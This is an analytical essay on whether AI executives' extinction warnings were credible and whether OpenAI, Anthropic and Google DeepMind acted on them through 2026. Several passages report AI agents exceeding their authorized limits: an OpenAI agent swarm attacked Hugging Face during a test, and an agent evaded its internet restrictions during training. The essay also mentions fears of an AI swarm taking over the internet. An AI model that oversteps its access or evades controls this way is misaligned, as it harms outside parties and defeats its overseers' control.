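That conclusion is tentative, because people may judge a chief executive by his company's products, by his politics or on very little information. Many may not know who Amodei is. Pew found that only 6 per cent of adults used Claude, compared with 44 per cent who used ChatGPT. Anthropic came 15th in Axios' ranking of the hundred most visible companies, so distrust of its chief executive doesn't necessarily extend to the company. Common Dreams (2026) reported that August that Amodei had his own explanation, which was that Americans distrusted big technology companies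 because they assumed the industry was always "cooking up some new way" to cheat them.

The September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults best illustrates the public's combination of fear and distrust. By then Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk had supported him. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, but 73 per cent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

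### Arguing against one's own interest

Psychologists have long known that speakers gain credibility by saying something that seems to go against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, participants read arguments about the power of courts and prosecutors, which the researchers attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the authorities should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued, against his own interest, that they should have more.

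In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that listeners form an expectation of what a speaker will say, based on who he is and whom he is addressing. If he says what they expected, they can attribute it to his background or his wish to please, but if he says the opposite, they are more likely to conclude that he is responding to the facts. They distinguished two suspicions that a surprising message can remove: a *reporting bias*, meaning that the speaker knows the truth but won't tell it, and a *knowledge bias*, meaning that his experience has given him a distorted picture.

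Everyone who read the criminal's argument for tougher courts knew that it went against his interest, but listeners disagree about whether Altman's warning that his product might kill everyone goes against his. The research predicts that the warning will persuade people who think it hurts his business and won't persuade people who think it helps. It can't show which group understands the AI business better.

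The executives face the second suspicion too. People who believed early on that AI would become enormously powerful were more likely than others to found AI companies, and the founders have since spent years among people who agree with them. A listener could be certain that Amodei was sincere and still think his career had led him to overestimate what AI could do. Proof that the warning hurt his business would remove only the suspicion that he was lying.

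Believing the warning could reduce a listener's trust in the people who gave it. If the warning is true, they are building something that might cause extinction, which is a reason to want somebody else in charge. The AI Policy Institute therefore doesn't contradict itself when it reports on its website that 82 per cent of voters don't trust executives to regulate themselves, and then immediately cites the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as evidence of danger.

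Two press commentaries from 2026 gave different reasons for distrusting the executives. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, written after an attack on Altman's home, called the warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". It argued that the executives had put themselves in a difficult position, since they were now telling everyone to calm down. *AI’s PR is in the toilet*, a column on the conservative site Blaze Media, took the warnings more or less at face value and described distrust as natural if the executives meant what they said. It compared the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted".

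Resigning doesn't remove every suspicion either. When Coxon left Anthropic, he stressed that his warning was not a marketing ploy, but Interia reports that some commentators didn't believe him. People who had already decided that talk of extinction was advertising could see even a resignation as more advertising.

### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares measured opinion immediately before and after a single warning. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

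About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. In the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

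| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range for the probability | 40–60 per cent | 60–80 per cent |
| Mean probability, using the middle of each range | 50.5 per cent | 56.9 per cent |
| Agreed with the extinction statement | 93 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Strongly agreed with it | 73 per cent | 85 per cent |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The biggest shift was among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

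This audience was very unlike the public. Its members had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and they arrived with a median estimate of about 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5 per cent. Some people may also have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what he hoped for, although the anonymous survey would have reduced that pressure. Kestin and Soares had no control group and didn't ask again weeks later, so we don't know whether the new opinions lasted. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their sample and method.

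The study is weaker still as evidence about Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. Soares has a book to sell and an organization to support, but he doesn't run a company that builds AI, so the audience could not suspect him of promoting its products. Even if his talk persuaded newcomers, an executive making the same argument might have persuaded them more by seeming to speak against his own interest, or less by seeming to promote his company. Only one person gave the warning, so the study can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker.

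Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't separate them either, because the groups read headlines on different subjects rather than the same warning from different people. Researchers could test this better by showing everyone the same paragraph about extinction, randomly attributed to the head of an AI company, a university scientist or no one, and asking what people thought the speaker stood to gain or lose. If the research from the 1960s and 1970s applies, the executive should be most persuasive to people who think the warning will cost him money and least persuasive to people who think it will make him richer. The researchers would need to ask separately whether people believed the warning and whether they would trust the speaker to build the technology, since naming him could affect the two answers in opposite directions.

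## Did the companies later act on their warnings?

The companies acted on their warnings late and only in part. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI opposed rules much like the ones Altman had asked for, and it abandoned its most expensive safety promise within a year. Anthropic acted more consistently with its warnings, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Later that year, both companies held back training or finished models, even though this hurt them somewhat. Hassabis kept asking for oversight, though Google doesn't seem to have given up much because of his warnings.

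All three leaders had said in 2023 that the worst dangers would come from future systems, so they could sell the chatbots of the day and oppose strict rules for them without contradicting themselves. A fairer test is how they treated rules and precautions meant for stronger models, and what they did once such models existed. Actions that required no sacrifice from a company are weak evidence that it took the warnings seriously.

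### OpenAI up to 2025

In May 2023 Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union, then withdrew the threat two days later. It did OpenAI no harm. He was worried that the AI Act might class models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring heavy legal duties. In June TIME reported, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models out of that class. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved that June didn't automatically class them as high risk.

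TIME contrasted this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. The two do conflict, but less than it seems, because OpenAI lobbied before he gave his warnings, and the lobbying concerned GPT-3, which hardly anyone thought could threaten humanity. He also told Senator Hirono openly that he wanted licences for future systems, not current ones. The documents do show that OpenAI had never welcomed regulation in general, though someone who read only the "Regulate me" headlines might have believed it had.

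On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI gave the dangers of such AI as its reason, including "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". This was the closest OpenAI came in 2023 to a completed securitization in Floyd's sense.

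It was also a promise to give up something valuable. A chip that runs safety experiments can't train or run a product at the same time, and OpenAI was short of chips. (The promise was a little less generous than it sounded, because "secured so far" fixed the amount while the company's total kept growing.)

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing several people who knew about the team's work, that it never received the promised share of computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups and kept working on the problem, but it doesn't seem to have published figures showing that it kept its promise. Of everything OpenAI did before 2026, this failure counts most heavily against Altman,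 because keeping the promise required no law or agreement with a rival.

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused serious harm. The bill was milder than what Altman had suggested to the Senate in that it required no licence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, still opposed it in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

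There are good reasons to prefer one national law to many state laws, but a company that cites them should support a national law. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, favoured light regulation. According to the Washington Post, Altman told the senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He still supported sensible regulation that did not slow the industry down.

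His 2025 testimony is hard to reconcile with his proposal two years earlier for an agency that could take licences away. He may have changed his mind about China, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American developers with a strong model that January. But both times he told a committee roughly what its chairman hoped to hear, and he lost nothing by either answer, so neither is good evidence of whether he feared AI at the time. The later testimony does show that listeners could not rely much on his earlier request.

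### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to attack that target. OpenAI then paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards.

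Altman moved back towards his 2023 position on regulation. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had argued that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Four days later, Altman added that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before they began.

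Later that month an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training, so OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It has since said the pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, and complained that it made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

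OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of how seriously it took its own incidents in 2026 than of what Altman believed in 2023. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and an executive who thought the danger imaginary would usually avoid doing so. But OpenAI had reasons to pause even if its leaders didn't believe AI could cause extinction. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and few businesses would buy a model that went beyond its instructions.

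In 2023, Sam Altman told Senator Hawley that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and would have to stop. Three years later, OpenAI found something of that kind and did stop, although only for a while.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Altman and Greg Brockman went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. They said OpenAI would publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures were commercially sensitive, and would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software developer's blog, Tech Trenches, points out that they named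 no numerical limit, no timetable and no body to enforce one. Publishing the perplexity figures would be a small sacrifice, but the rest of the proposal has not required OpenAI to give anything up so far.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei's testimony. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the protections each level needed. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its protections could handle, the company would pause training until the protections caught up. It could loosen this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

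The promise required little in 2023 because no model was close to the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make biological weapons. Amodei had described this danger to the senators, and the company spent money and effort guarding against it.

Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. It first asked legislators to weaken the bill, partly by removing the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped soften a safety bill, but it ended up closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI or Google did, and its position gave Newsom one less excuse for a veto.

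Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This removed the most useful part of the promise, because a pause hurts a company most when rivals are close behind, and by 2026 they almost always were. Anthropic also had strong rivals in 2023, when it made the promise without that condition, so the existence of rivals doesn't explain the change. More likely, the company changed the promise because it was closer to the point where it might have to keep it.

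### What Anthropic held back

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

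His plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was the only one a company could take entirely alone. That step lets outsiders see whether a company keeps its promises, but doesn't by itself restrain what the company does.

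The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have had less access than an employee would. He thinks the companies mean well but have trade secrets to protect. According to Tech Trenches, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on its work inside Anthropic in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published an awkward estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

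Amodei also had to explain why he wanted a pause in 2026 but hadn't supported one in 2023. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense back then", because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of strong models by studying the weak ones they had. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a decent reason for not signing the March 2023 letter, but it explains less well why Anthropic was loosening its own rule about pausing in February 2026, when the models were already strong.

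On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued.

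Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that Amodei said was rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. But a company that works at twice last year's speed for the other 46 weeks of the year still makes 92 weeks' worth of progress by last year's standard. (This comparison is rough because METR's estimate doesn't measure pretraining alone.) A six-week delay may help Anthropic's engineers finish particular tasks, but it wouldn't slow the pace to what it was when Amodei was less worried.

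Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the investor risks in its prospectus. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the delay was probably genuine. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

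Anthropic made a larger sacrifice with an earlier model, Mythos, if Amodei's account is right. He wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic could have sold access to it immediately. Anthropic held it back in the same year that it weakened its formal promise to pause, so in this case its conduct was better than its written policy.

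### The draft bill

Amodei's public proposals were also stricter than the bill his company was circulating in Washington. Politico obtained a draft in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

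Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could have halted it on its own. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that any such override should be "surgical".

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

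Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't also limit regulation, and that Anthropic would revise the part about state laws. The blogger thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for.

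Cimino's explanation is plausible, since a company that wants a law has to propose one that can pass. But the episode makes Amodei's essays less informative about what Anthropic asks for in private. Six weeks after the leak, he wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed. He may have always thought so, or he may have changed his mind because of the criticism.

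### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has the least on record, partly because he doesn't control Google. By September 2026 he was Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, but other people decided how the company lobbied.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It lists levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and describes tests to detect when a model is approaching them. That month, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report until weeks later. TIME reported that August that sixty British politicians had accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it had kept its commitments. Publishing the report promptly would have taken Google very little effort, so the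 delay suggests that nobody senior treated it as urgent.

Google opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it urged the Trump administration to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. In February 2025 it also dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, though this has little to do with extinction. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014.

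Hassabis said Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to the standards body he had proposed in July, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. On 30 November he supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that all three companies had pleaded for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic had each held something back, but Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable pause in its training.

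### What they signed together

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This was a much greater demand than the extinction statement had made. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed when it appeared.

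The leaders' decision not to back the ban didn't contradict the extinction statement, which had named no remedy, but it shows the limit of what they would support. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, which sounds similar to the ban. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it was about to lose control, whereas the ban would give scientists and the public a say.

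On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord at the White House, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of VandeHei and Allen's column, there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", so he presumably did not think the accord was enough.

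### Money in the 2026 elections

People connected with the companies also paid to influence who would write the laws. They gave mostly to two networks of super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table's figures for the gifts by Amodei and Anthropic come from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and the rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

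| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors from the three companies | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
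| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were also large donors to Leading the Future, giving $12.5 million each in 2025. Andreessen had attacked the extinction warnings from the start, so his gift was consistent with his opinions. Brockman's is harder to understand, because he had co-written OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence, which called for an international inspectorate, before becoming a leading donor to a group that fought strict rules.

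The two networks spent $21.3 million on a Democratic primary in New York, by Sledge's count. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent roughly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. Many OpenAI employees were angry, and Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million.

Brockman gave his own money, which partly separates Altman from the gift, but Brockman was OpenAI's president, and the two men jointly published the November proposal for limits on superintelligence. None of these gifts was much of a sacrifice, since Brockman's $25 million was less than 0.1% of his stake in OpenAI and Amodei's $1 million was a far smaller fraction of his stake in Anthropic. The gifts do show what the donors wanted from Congress, and Amodei's was consistent with his warnings while Brockman's was not.

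### If we stop, the others won't

The leaders mainly defend their conduct by arguing that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to somebody less careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to help develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

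A sincere person can reason this way. In an invented example, the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays and has an even chance of leading, the risk is 15 per cent, so it should stay. But its presence may also make every company hurry, leaving less time for safety work. If that adds six points to the risk whoever leads, the risk is 21 per cent, and dropping out would have been safer.

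Nobody knows how large that addition is. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. He has good grounds for saying that rivals have copied some of its safety practices, as OpenAI did with the embedded evaluators. But he is judging a strategy he chose himself, and his fortune depends on the verdict.

Each company has also made the argument about the others. Altman told Musk in 2015 that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would be safe. They can't all be the careful company that keeps a careless one from winning, so an outsider who accepts the argument still has to decide which of them it applies to.

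The argument also justifies some speed better than it justifies full speed. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which leaves room for a delay of several weeks, as Anthropic's own delay shows. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) goes much further. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, while the two countries negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei about rivals comes from how hard each thinks the safety problem is. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so a lead of several months can't be enough without an agreement. Amodei appears to think it could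 take much less time.

The defence that a company can't stop because its competitors won't doesn't excuse opposing rules that would bind those competitors too. It gives the company an unusually strong reason to want a law that makes them all stop, or at least take the same precautions. SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic alike. A company could still oppose a badly written law, or fear that a state law would do nothing about China, but OpenAI and Google would then have needed to push just as hard for a better one. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be disastrous.

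The defence also doesn't cover promises that a company made when it already knew about its rivals. OpenAI knew about Google and Anthropic when it promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power, and Google knew about its competitors when it promised to be open about its tests. Circumstances can change, but a company that finds a promise too hard to keep can say so publicly and explain what it will do instead. Anthropic at least rewrote its policy publicly.

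In his reply to the second essay, thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. The answer would help show how much of the case for continuing depends on rivals. Amodei had given two other reasons against a pause, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, and both would still apply if China and every American company agreed to stop. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he didn't say what evidence would convince him.
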